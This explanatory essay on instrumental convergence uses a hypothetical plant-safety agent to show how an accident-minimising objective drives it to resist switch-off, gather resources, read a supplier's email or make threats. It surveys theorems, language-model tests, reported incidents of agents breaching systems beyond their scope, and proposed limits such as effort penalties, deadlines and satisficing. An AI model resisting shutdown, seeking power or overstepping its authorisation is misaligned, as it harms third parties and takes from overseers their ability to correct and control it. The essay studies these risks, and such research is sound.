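The agent's utility depends only on whether an accident happens. The agent can affect the chance of an accident directly, for example by lowering the pressure in the tank. A stuck valve can also cause an accident, and the valve is electric, so it can stick when the power fails. The power comes from the grid, which depends on the weather and on its transformers, and trade policy affects which company supplies those transformers.

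To test a variable that the decision doesn't affect, add an arrow from it to the decision. Then trace every path between the variable and the utility, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path is open unless something on it blocks it, and there are two ways to block it:

- The path runs through the decision or an observed variable, either as a link in a chain of causes or as a common cause of its two neighbours.
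- Two arrows on the path meet at a variable, and the agent observes neither that variable nor anything that it affects.

The observation is worthless if every path is blocked, whatever the probabilities, but if at least one path is open, some set of probabilities that fits the diagram gives the observation a positive value. Everitt and colleagues proved both results for problems with a single decision. They note that the method can't measure how strong an incentive is, so a variable with an open path may still be worth only one in a trillion.

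For the plant, the test gives these results:

| What the agent already observes | What else may be worth observing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Valve, grid, weather, supplier, politics |
| The supplier's exact condition | Valve, grid, weather |
| The grid's exact condition | Valve |
| The valve's exact condition | None of the others |
| A valve sensor that can be wrong | The valve itself, grid, weather, supplier, politics |

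If the agent can observe the valve's state exactly, it doesn't need to know what caused that state, at least when it is only deciding whether to lower the pressure. Learning that a storm made the valve stick, for example, would not help. But real sensors can always be wrong to some extent, so all the remote variables are still relevant, because a storm warning is then further evidence about whether the valve is working.

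The agent also depends more on remote variables the further ahead it plans. If it has to order a transformer a year in advance, it can't observe what condition the valve will be in next winter. It has to use what it can observe now, perhaps the supplier's order book or a pending trade bill.

A second route to the accident can make remote variables relevant again. Suppose the transformer supplier also writes the plant's control software, which adds the path supplier → software → accident to the diagram. The supplier is now worth watching even if the agent observes the valve and the grid exactly, and so is the weather. If the grid fails on a calm day, the supplier's transformers are a likely cause, so the agent has reason to check the supplier's software too. It has much less reason to suspect the supplier if the grid fails in a storm. In the diagram, the arrows from the weather and the supplier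 meet at the grid, so once the agent observes the grid, the weather becomes evidence about the supplier.

Everitt and colleagues give a more familiar example, a university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. A system that sees the school gains nothing from also seeing race, but if the designers hide the school, race becomes worth observing. Likewise, if the owners removed a sensor near the tank, their agent would have more reason to observe more distant variables.

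An agent can also respond to a variable without watching it. If trade policy affects the supplier, the supplier affects the grid, and the grid affects the valve, then an agent that sees only the valve will still act differently when trade policy changes. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. So removing remote variables from an agent's sensors doesn't make its behaviour independent of them.

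### From watching to influencing

In the example with one crew, a reliable grid forecast reduced the day's accident risk from 3.45 to 1.45 in a million. Suppose the agent could instead make sure that the grid held, perhaps through a contract that gave the plant priority. It would then send the crew to the valve every time, and the risk would be 1 in a million. Controlling the grid therefore reduces the risk by 2.45 in a million, compared with 2 in a million for observing it.

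Controlling any variable is at least as good for the agent as only observing it, if control takes no extra resources and the variable has the same effects whether the agent sets it or it comes about by itself. An agent that only observes can't choose the value, so it gets the average of the best results it can achieve under each one, while an agent in control can pick the value with the best result, which is never below that average.

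An agent can also benefit from controlling a variable that it gains nothing from observing. An exact valve sensor makes a storm warning redundant, for example, but the agent would still be better off without the storm. Everitt and colleagues prove that a variable can have value of control only if a chain of arrows still leads from it to the utility after we remove any arrows that carry useless observations to the decision. Every variable in the plant diagram meets this condition.

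The agent can't control some variables, such as a storm. Everitt and colleagues therefore also define the instrumental control incentive, which applies only to variables that the agent can influence. It requires a chain of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. If the agent can only schedule repairs, the valve lies on such a chain but the supplier does not. Letting the agent place orders would add the supplier and, through the supplier, the grid. If it could also email members of parliament, it could influence politics too. The goal is the same in each case, and the owners have changed only the actions that the agent can take.

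Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks. The system may therefore show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user is easier to predict. They propose scoring the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. The plant's owners could similarly score their agent on the accidents that a model predicts would happen if the agent left the grid alone. The agent would still have a reason to maintain the backup generator, but none to interfere with the grid. The prediction would have to exclude the agent's influence on the grid completely, which is hard to ensure.

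Sometimes the agent has a reason to influence a variable just to get better information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) treats this as one source of an incentive to intervene. At the plant, the agent might press the supplier to report every defect within a day. The report itself wouldn't prevent an accident, but it would help the agent choose its next repair. It can therefore be difficult to let an agent watch without letting it interfere, because it often has to interfere to get better information.

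### Resources and staying switched on

Some things help with nearly every cause on the list. Money can buy a valve, a generator or a flood barrier, and computing power improves forecasts. Both also help against causes that nobody has thought of yet. When an agent pursues such things because they help it reach another goal, they are called instrumental goals. Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), called them "drives", meaning tendencies that an AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge, and he notes that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though many have that as an instrumental goal.

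Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that the robot would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off, and would try to acquire more resources, because they make almost any goal easier to achieve. Bostrom states the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Both Omohundro and Bostrom reason from what it would be rational for an agent to do, and neither offers experiments on AI systems.

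Bostrom imagines a very powerful agent that cares only about what happens in one small region of space. It would still have a reason to gather resources from outside, because they could help it plan better and build stronger defences around the region. If further resources kept getting easier to acquire, it might go on adding safeguards indefinitely, despite steeply declining returns. Bostrom's agent is a superintelligence with advanced space technology, which no plant's AI has, but the example shows that a goal can be confined to one site, such as a plant, while the means of achieving it extend well beyond.

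Whether the agent stays switched on is another variable that affects the risk of an accident. Suppose that it has dealt with valve failure and loss of outside power, and will deal with the flood if it keeps running. If someone switches it off first, nobody will deal with the flood, and the year's risk will be higher by 1 in 100,000. A 10 per cent chance of a switch-off therefore lowers the agent's expected utility by 1 in 1,000,000, so preventing the switch-off would raise its expected utility by exactly as much as stopping the saboteur would.

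The yes-or-no objective doesn't distinguish acceptable ways of achieving these things from unacceptable ones. Omohundro expects such agents to acquire information through trade and better sensors, but also by spying and breaking in. The plant's utility function has no penalty for reading a supplier's private email. If doing so lowered the overall accident risk by one in a billion, the agent would have a reason to do it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, questions how far the convergence thesis holds, but he too finds that rationality favours choices that leave less to chance.

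### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if using effort doesn't reduce the agent's utility. If every measure at the plant reduced utility by 5 in a million, flood protection would still be worthwhile, because it adds 10 in a million, but the defence against sabotage would not. Bostrom attaches the same condition to his paperclip example, which works only if further testing has no relevant downside for the agent. Limiting the supply of effort is different from making its use reduce utility. An agent with 900 hours and no other use for them will use all 900.

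The agent also needs enough time. If each measure took a month, it could deal with at most twelve causes in a year. The period the goal covers also matters, because a three-year campaign to change trade policy does nothing for this year's accident risk. A one-year goal therefore removes the incentive to influence slow variables, but the agent still has an incentive to keep reducing the risk by faster means until the year ends.

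The agent can watch remote variables only if its model of the world contains them. A controller that represents only pressure, temperature and valve positions can't rank its plans by their effect on an election. A system built on a language model probably can, since its training text covers suppliers, storms and elections. The model doesn't have to be accurate for the agent to act on it. If the agent thinks the probability of the tenth cause is equally likely to be one in a trillion or zero, the average is half of one in a trillion, which is still above zero. A wrong arrow in its causal diagram could even lead it to watch something that has no effect on the plant.

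The invented plant also has harmless protective measures, while real ones often carry risks of their own. An extra valve, for example, can leak. If every measure had a 1 in 5,000,000 chance of causing an accident, the agent should still act against the saboteur, a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, but not against the fifth cause, a 1 in 10,000,000 risk. A maximiser would then stop adding equipment for the sake of safety alone. It could still use free observations to look for safer measures.

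Finally, the agent has to be a maximiser. An agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.9999 can stop after the first two causes, because the table gives an expected utility of 0.99998889 at that point. But a plan that goes on to the supplier and the trade ministry is also acceptable, and the agent has no reason under this rule to prefer the shorter plan.

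## How strong is this pull, and do present AI systems show it?

The plant agent's interest in suppliers and politics follows from simple arithmetic about an ideal maximiser. Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to the systems people build. They disagree partly about several theorems that are supposed to show that capable agents are dangerous under almost any goal. They also disagree about what language models do on long tasks, where the evidence is still thin.

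### A theorem about fixed objectives

In March 2026 Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the score contains a very large amount of information about what the designer wants.

Their definition of catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, and will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen score is far more dangerous, because it will rearrange the world into whatever scores highest. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes.

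To see why so much information is needed, imagine sorting all possible outcomes at random into a million piles. The agent will turn out to be able to reach the outcomes in only one pile, and the designer doesn't know which. Since the agent will choose the outcome with the highest score in that pile, the designer needs a score that puts a safe outcome at the top of nearly every pile. That takes about a million times as much information as getting one pile right. The general result has the same form:

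information needed, in bits ≥ (1 / A) × D

D = T × log2(T / b) + (1 − T) × log2((1 − T) / (1 − b))

A measures how attainable outcomes are. It is the highest probability, across outcomes, that a capable agent could bring an outcome about if it tried, with each probability averaged over the environments the agent might face. T is the threshold for catastrophe, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. The baseline b is the average true value that results from maximising the best score anyone could choose without information, plus half the standard deviation of that true value.

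With invented figures of T = 0.5, b = 0.001 and A = 1 in 1,000,000, D is about 4 bits and the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Four million human comparisons of two outputs would meet that bound if each supplied one bit. The theorem therefore rules out a safe objective in practice only if the true figures are much more extreme.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent, for which an outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. They estimate that specifying one such history might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them as alternatives. But this estimate depends on how well an agent can generalise. The basic theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of all the others, so learning that one explosion is bad provides no information about the next. A second version allows perfect generalisation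 within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. They argue that the multiplier 1/A could stay about as large in that case, and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. Human values seem to have far more structure than either version allows, since someone who knows why a fire at one plant is bad also knows a good deal about why a flood would be.

The theorem bears on the plant argument's assumption that the agent has only a short objective to guide it. At 8 bits per character, "keep the plant safe" is 152 bits long, far below even the modest bound above. The two-valued utility function also contains very little information. But a language model interprets the instruction using what it learned about people's wishes in training, and that information counts too.

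The plant agent is dangerous because it keeps working as long as small gains remain, but the danger in the theorem comes from what the score leaves out. Marklund and colleagues show this with their energy-grid agent. Most outages on the grid are protective shutdowns that sensors trigger, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds to reduce the number of outages. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the periodic tests. A designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

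The theorem holds only under certain conditions. A best policy must exist, and the agent must know its environment well enough to find it. The invented plant has no best policy, so the theorem could apply only to a version with a finite list of causes. The designer must also fix the score before the agent starts learning about its environment. If people can correct the objective as the agent works, the theorem no longer applies. It also doesn't directly cover models that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning, because such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it.

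More encouragingly, Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer provides, some combination of score and degree of optimisation lets the agent do better than the uninformed baseline. This holds provided that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. The proof doesn't specify that degree of optimisation, but it suggests that the danger depends on the agent's capability as well as its objective.

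### Does almost any goal lead to power?

Other arguments start with an agent whose goals are unknown. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers an agent that maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He proves that if one position offers everything another does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra options extend its range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the more powerful position, and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

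This covers some familiar instrumental goals, including survival and free information. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it has every option it would have if destroyed, and usually others. Tarsney notes that the case of free information is closely connected to Good's theorem.

Real choices rarely have this form, because gaining one option usually means losing another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one has an expected utility of 1 in A and 11/12 in B, so it prefers A. An agent that is happy with only one outcome has an expected utility of 1/9 in A and 1/4 in B, so it prefers B. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that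 no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

The plant agent's goal is known, however, and resembles that of the agent that prefers A. It is content with any year that has no accident, so it mainly wants to be able to rule out bad outcomes. Tarsney's negative result therefore matters more for agents whose goals emerged from training than for one with a written objective. The point about trade-offs does apply to the plant, because the argument there assumed that taking one protective measure doesn't stop the agent from taking another.

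Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would find that attractive, he writes, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power had very large downsides. Suppose the agent in the invented plant has dealt with valve failure and loss of outside power, and has no ordinary way to make the plant safer. Its expected utility is 0.99998889, so even complete control of the world could add only 1.11 in 100,000. A bid for control that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident would therefore lower its expected utility.

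But the objective counts only accidents. If a failed bid led only to a fine or the agent's own shutdown, the agent would lose nothing, since it had no useful work left to do. Even a tiny chance of success would then make the attempt worthwhile. The pull on this agent is therefore so weak that a small accident risk outweighs it, but it still determines what the agent does if nothing in the objective counts against the bid.

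Tarsney's results assume that the agent maximises expected utility, but he is sceptical of the common argument that training must eventually turn any capable agent into a maximiser. He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza together and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict is more likely when agents want different things and won't give way.

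Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more critical. He separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- Some things, such as money, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

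The argument that AI will take power from humanity requires the last claim, and Thorstad thinks the argument's defenders have mostly supported the weaker ones. An agent with several goals may refuse to pursue one of them in a way that would severely damage the others. Thorstad writes that he would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

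This objection concerns the plant argument's assumption that the agent cares about nothing except accidents. An agent that literally maximised the yes-or-no objective would have none of Thorstad's scruples, but Thorstad doubts that developers will build such agents by mistake. He accepts that some misalignment is likely, but a system can be misaligned and harmless, for example if it values green tea slightly too much. He also argues that language models understand instructions too well to interpret them so crudely. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

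That answer is some evidence that the model can recognise an absurd reading of its instructions, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do over hundreds of steps if nobody asked it whether each step was acceptable.

Thorstad also examines the best-known formal argument, a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. They show that most ways of swapping the rewards between states favour moves that keep more options open, or at least that no majority is against such moves. In the standard model, a switched-off agent is in a single state that it can never leave. Shutdown therefore offers very few options, and most assignments of reward favour avoiding it.

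Thorstad's neatest reply changes the model by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most assignments of reward favour going in. Designers then have an easy way to make agents harmless, if agents really would go in. But if agents would stay out because they see that Dreamland is hardly different from being switched off, counting options is a poor way to predict whether they will resist shutdown.

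Thorstad also objects that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about the actual agent. He would rather help an old lady at a crossing than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, because he could commit many more crimes than kindnesses, but that doesn't make him lucky to be law-abiding. The same may be true of an agent that learns its values from reasonable training. Even if the theorem did predict that agents avoid shutdown, it wouldn't show that they take resources from people, a further step that Turner and colleagues offered as a conjecture.

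These objections don't weaken the arithmetic about the plant, because it doesn't depend on counting goals or options. The plant's agent avoids being switched off only because it still has risks to remove. It would have no reason to choose Dreamland, since counting sheep doesn't prevent accidents. The argument does depend on somebody giving a maximiser exactly that safety objective.

Tarsney and Thorstad agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that power is useful for many purposes, and neither thinks this alone shows that a catastrophe will follow. They disagree mainly about how well a randomly drawn goal represents the goals of a trained system. More theorems about random goals probably won't settle that, because the answer depends on which goals training produces.

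### Tests with language models

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue a limited goal for a long time without turning it into an unlimited one. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in a summary post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that they wanted to know whether the old worry about runaway reinforcement-learning agents still mattered. The tests used two small models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten trials of 100 steps, choosing an amount to consume or harvest at every step.

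In the simplest test, each model had to keep one quantity near a set-point, a target where too much is as bad as too little, while random changes pushed the quantity up and down. Both models mostly succeeded, compensating when the value fell and waiting when it rose too high.

Both models did much worse with two quantities, even though the quantities were independent and each had a target of 100. They sometimes pushed one far above its target. In one GPT-4o mini run, the model held both close to 100 for the first few steps and then lost control of the second. The table shows selected steps from that run.

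| Step | Amount added to the second quantity | Distance above its target |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 33 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 35 | 35 | 418 |
| 44 | 75 | 871 |
| 96 | 310 | 10,027 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

In another run, the same model kept control for about 40 steps before the second quantity began to climb, eventually finishing 227 above the target. So in at least some runs, the models drifted from holding a value to pushing it up. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models had trouble waiting. When a quantity is too high, the right response is to add nothing and let it fall. The models could do this with one quantity but often failed when there were two.

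Another test had no upper limits, but each extra unit brought less benefit than the last, so the best strategy was to build up two totals evenly. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort fairly evenly for several steps, then put everything into the first total, which ended at 1,076 against 154 for the second. Telling the models to balance the totals helped but didn't prevent every failure. With that hint, one GPT-4o mini run still ended at 125 and 1,105, while a Claude 3.5 Haiku run ended at a much more even 659 and 571.

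The remaining test involved harvesting a resource that grew back. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units even though the stock was at its maximum of 20, when an agent trying to acquire as much as possible would have taken more.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report overall failure rates. They selected excerpts to illustrate the kinds of failure and published the full logs, so readers can count the failures themselves. Even then, ten trials would give only a rough estimate. For example, a fault that affects one run in four has about a 6 per cent chance of not appearing in ten runs.

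They conclude that the failures resemble runaway optimisation and aren't just a loss of context. The resemblance is real, but the mechanism may be quite different from the plant agent's. That agent adds another measure because it correctly calculates that doing so raises its expected utility. GPT-4o mini kept adding to a quantity it was instructed to hold near 100, so each addition made things worse by the stated objective.

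One explanation they propose is that the model imitates its own earlier answers. It could see the history of its actions, which it didn't need for the task, and a series such as 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy to continue. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, or that training may have taught them to add objectives together as if one could fully replace another. The tests can't yet separate these explanations. For the plant's owners, these results mean that an agent may fail to keep to a bounded objective even if they write it correctly.

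Newer models may be better at holding on to a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026) describes a simulation in which language-model agents traded shares and had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. The paper reports that recent agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they received a record of a weaker agent drifting from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct course.

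Both findings are relevant to the assumption that the plant agent will pursue the same goal all year. An agent that took over the plant's log from a careless predecessor might adopt its habits and so never follow the maximiser's plan. An agent that resisted drift better would be more dependable if its goal was good, but harder to redirect if its goal was bad. The goal in the simulation was also open-ended, since a fund can always make more profit. The results therefore don't show whether an agent would stop once it had made enough.

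*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures that are closer to that question. Agents commonly keep searching a topic after they have found the key information. When several agents work together, one that checks results may reject an answer that already meets the overall goal. Similar failures at the plant would be an agent that kept requesting inspection reports after it had enough evidence to choose a valve, or one that sent every valve back for another test.

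The paper attributes this behaviour to goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the whole task, although it resembles the endless checking that Bostrom imagined for his paperclip agent. The agent starts searching to find an answer and continues even when further searching contributes little. A maximiser that accounted for the resources that searching uses would stop at that point, so the failure is evidence that agents can persist for reasons other than maximisation.

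### Agents that went beyond their authorised scope

In 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported several cases of more capable agents exceeding their authorisation. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a model's release after internal safety tests.

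These cases are relevant to persistence because they show that agents can carry a task past the boundary people meant to set. METR judged that the agents in the Hugging Face attack mainly wanted to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The plant agent looks beyond the site for a similar reason, because something outside affects its result.

But the Anthropic and OpenAI agents were taking part in hacking exercises, not trying to keep the probability of an accident low. An agent in such an exercise may break into the wrong system because it misunderstands which targets are allowed, or because training has rewarded it for getting in by any route. A collection of incidents also leaves out the runs in which agents stopped where they should have, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

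A direct test would give an agent a plant to protect, a repair that was clearly good enough, and plenty of time and access to the supplier's records. The researchers would then vary how much effort each further step took. A maximiser that counted this effort would do more when steps were easy and stop when the effort outweighed the benefit, while an agent stuck in a habit would continue regardless. An agent that worked like a competent safety engineer might stop after the repair even if further steps took no effort. We can't tell from the theorems or the incidents which of these a real system would be, because the theorems assume a maximiser and nobody varied the goal or the effort required in the incidents. The BioBlue tests come closest in form, but their models were small and their tasks involved no risk of an accident.

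## Does it help to cap the objective or to accept "safe enough"?

The plant's owners can change their agent's objective without knowing whether the agent is a true maximiser. They could cap the utility it can earn, penalise it for effort, give it a deadline, or let it accept any plan with a low enough probability of an accident. These limits have different effects on an agent that can always lower the risk a little more, but people easily confuse them because all four make the goal sound finite.

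### A cap on utility

A cap helps when an agent could otherwise keep earning more points. Suppose an agent gets one point for every tonne the plant produces and expects to make 100 tonnes by ordinary means. It finds a reckless scheme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a million tonnes, and otherwise nothing. The scheme is worth 1,000 expected points, so the agent prefers it. If the owners stop counting at 100 tonnes, the scheme is worth only 0.1 expected points, so the agent turns it down.

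Capping the safety goal doesn't help, because no year can score more than 1 anyway. Lowering the cap to, say, 0.98 doesn't help either, because that only rescales the function.

The agent in Bostrom's example that recounts its finished paperclips has the same problem. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in his book *Superintelligence*, lists such cases under "infrastructure profusion". Bostrom uses this term for an AI that turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense.

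If the agent has to make ten paperclips, the cap removes any reason to want an eleventh for its own sake, but the agent may still want one as a spare. Suppose 1 paperclip in 1,000 is defective, and the agent's goal is to have at least ten sound ones. With ten paperclips, it has about a 1 in 100 chance of falling short. An eleventh reduces that to about 5 in 100,000, and a twelfth to about 2 in 10 million.

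### A price on effort

If effort counts against the agent, it has a reason to stop. Let L be the loss from an accident, in dollars, and c the yearly cost of dealing with one cause. The agent now looks for the plan with the lowest total:

expected total = L × P(accident | plan) + c × (number of causes in the plan)

Cause number n has a yearly probability of 1 in 10^(n+2), so dealing with it is worthwhile only if the expected loss it would cause, L / 10^(n+2), is more than the cost c. With a loss of $1 billion and a cost of $5,000, a measure has to reduce the risk by more than 5 in a million, so the agent stops after dealing with the flood, as it did in the earlier example with that figure.

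| Loss from an accident | Causes dealt with at $5,000 each | Causes dealt with at $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3 | 6 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 9 |
| Infinite | All | All |

When the objective included only accidents, the size of the penalty made no difference. Now it determines where the agent stops, but a loss a thousand times larger moves that point by only three causes. So the owners can be quite wrong about the loss and still get a sensible stopping point.

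The owners can't call the loss infinite, though. Any reduction in risk would then be worth $5,000, and the agent would never reach the end of the list. Strictly speaking, the calculation also couldn't compare plans that leave any risk, because the expected loss would be infinite under all of them. The owners could fix this by ranking plans on accident risk first and using cost only to break ties, but the agent would then behave just like the original maximiser.

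When work gets cheaper, the agent also goes further down the list before stopping, as under the British rule on reasonable precautions. The agent has a reason to make its own work cheaper, since every dollar it saves counts in its favour.

The larger problem is that the agent counts only the costs that somebody has priced. In the earlier example, reading a supplier's private email lowers the accident risk by one in a billion. If an accident would cost $1 billion, that reduction is worth $1. If the computing costs ten cents and the objective puts no price on the supplier's privacy, the agent reads the email. A cost term can even steer the agent towards methods whose harms have no price. If a new valve costs $5,000 and the objective puts no price on threatening the supplier, threats look like a cheaper way to get better parts.

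The owners could add penalties for invading privacy, making threats, making noise and so on, but they would have to think of each one in advance. Some researchers have looked for a general penalty on changing the world, which would cover side effects that nobody listed.

### A deadline

In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, David Dalrymple (davidad) proposes a shutdown timer in place of a shutdown button. The AI stops at a fixed time, and people can change its instructions before they start it again. He argues that the timer also weakens the AI's incentive to gain power, because any power it gains has to be useful before the time runs out.

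A deadline works best against slow schemes. It doesn't tell the agent when it has done enough within the time it has. Arbital's broomstick has until 1 p.m. to fill the cauldron, and it still floods the workshop. A rule that the agent must stop when the cauldron is full isn't much better if the agent has to judge that for itself. A simple stopping condition that another device can check, such as the completion of ten job sheets, works better.

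If a plant needs care all year, we also have to decide which accidents count. Suppose each run lasts a month and the agent's score covers only that month. Overhauling the valve might take the whole month and raise that month's risk by 1 in 100,000, but make every later month much safer. The agent won't start the overhaul, because all the benefit comes after its run, and next month's agent will have the same reason to put it off.

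If accidents after the run also count, the agent has a reason to leave behind something that will keep working, such as a well-maintained valve, good notes for the next shift, or a second agent with no time limit. The owners might instead score the agent on the plant's estimated risk at handover, but that is again a probability the agent can always lower a little further, at least until the month ends.

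### An AI that wants to stop

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers making shutdown the AI's main goal. Such an AI would lack the usual reason to keep itself running, the one Omohundro gave for his chess robot. Conitzer credits earlier versions of the idea to Martin, Everitt and Hutter and to Goldstein and Robinson.

In his design, the AI works inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, and can reach its off-switch only by getting out of the inner one. The designers make the inner sandbox weak on purpose, so that an AI with any ability that would worry them can also get out quickly. For example, they might set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as it visits the site once. An AI that gained free access to the web would then use it to end its own run. A less capable AI can't reach the switch, so it pursues its second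 objective, which might be looking after the plant.

The pursuit of certainty can still cause trouble here. Conitzer worries that the AI might first launch other powerful AIs to make sure it really was off. The button has to end the run at once, because otherwise the AI might gather resources to press it many times.

He also sketches a proof that developers who use this method would never create a dangerous AI, and it needs strong assumptions:

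- For every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set must already be enough to reach the button.
- Developers must test an AI with roughly those lesser abilities before they build a stronger one.
- That AI must press the button immediately.
- The developers must then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer presents the proof mainly to show how hard it would be to make the scheme foolproof. The last assumption may be the weakest, because a company whose AI keeps turning itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

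Another of his concerns applies closely to the plant. The AI works well for a long time, people come to depend on it, and then it finds a way to shut itself down. Returning to an older AI might not help, because if a change in the world made this possible, such as a widely publicised discovery, the older AI could use it too.

Suppose the protections against the plant's first three causes work only while the AI is running, and the risk returns to its starting rate of 1.11 in 1,000 a year when it stops. A week without the AI would then add about 2.1 in 100,000 to the year's risk. If the owners' limit for the year is 1 in 100,000, the AI can be off for just under three days. Ending the run would stop the AI from operating its existing protections as well as from looking for more, so the owners need an agent that stops only the search.

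### Accepting a plan that is good enough

The remaining limit applies to the probability itself. Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how organisations make decisions, introduced the word "satisficing" in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), though the idea was already in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. Simon wanted to describe how people choose when they lack the information or computing power to find the best option. They take the first one they find that meets some standard. AI safety researchers apply the idea to nearly the opposite situation, where the agent could easily keep searching but they want it to stop.

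For the plant, the difference from a cap on utility lies in where the cap goes:

cap on utility: E[min(U, 1)] = P(no accident)

cap on probability: min(P(no accident), 0.99999)

Here E stands for the expected value and "min" for the smaller of two numbers. With a risk limit of 1 in 100,000, the plan that deals with two causes falls short because it leaves a risk of 1.11 in 100,000. The plan that deals with three leaves a risk of 1.11 in 1,000,000 and gets the full score of 0.99999. Dealing with more causes gets the same score, so the agent may stop after three.

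This works because the yes-or-no question is now about the plan. The agent can compare the plan's estimated risk with the limit and get a definite answer before acting.

Dalrymple proposes capping the score at a reasonable probability of success, and gives 98 per cent as an example. A cap that suits one task may be far too loose for another. At the plant, 98 per cent would be useless, because the chance of a year without an accident is already 99.89 per cent before the agent does any work.

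In the Arbital entry on tasks, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the broomstick the rule of filling the cauldron at least 90 per cent full with at least 95 per cent probability. The 90 per cent defines "full", and the 95 per cent lets the broomstick stop. Yudkowsky can't find a series of ever more laborious plans that would keep satisfying this rule better. He adds that the rule covers only the main goal, so some part of the AI might still try to improve something else, such as memory use, as far as possible. The plant agent could likewise accept a 1 in 100,000 risk while its scheduling program kept trying to cut another second from every repair.

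Setting the limit on expected utility can lead an agent to accept extreme gambles when its utility has no cap. An agent that accepts any plan expected to make at least nine paperclips would also accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 of them, because the expected number is ten. An agent whose utility stopped rising at nine paperclips would reject that gamble. The plant's objective avoids this problem because its utility is always 0 or 1.

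### Extreme plans pass as well

A satisficer can still choose a plan that extends to the supplier and the trade ministry. It could also close the plant, unless the owners set a minimum output. Arbital concedes that the broomstick could pass its test by flooding the workshop, because the rule doesn't forbid excess effort or damage.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, complains in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) that people get this wrong because they imagine a satisficer as an agent that makes the least effort it can and disturbs the world no more than it must. The usual definition requires neither, and it allows a great deal of bizarre behaviour.

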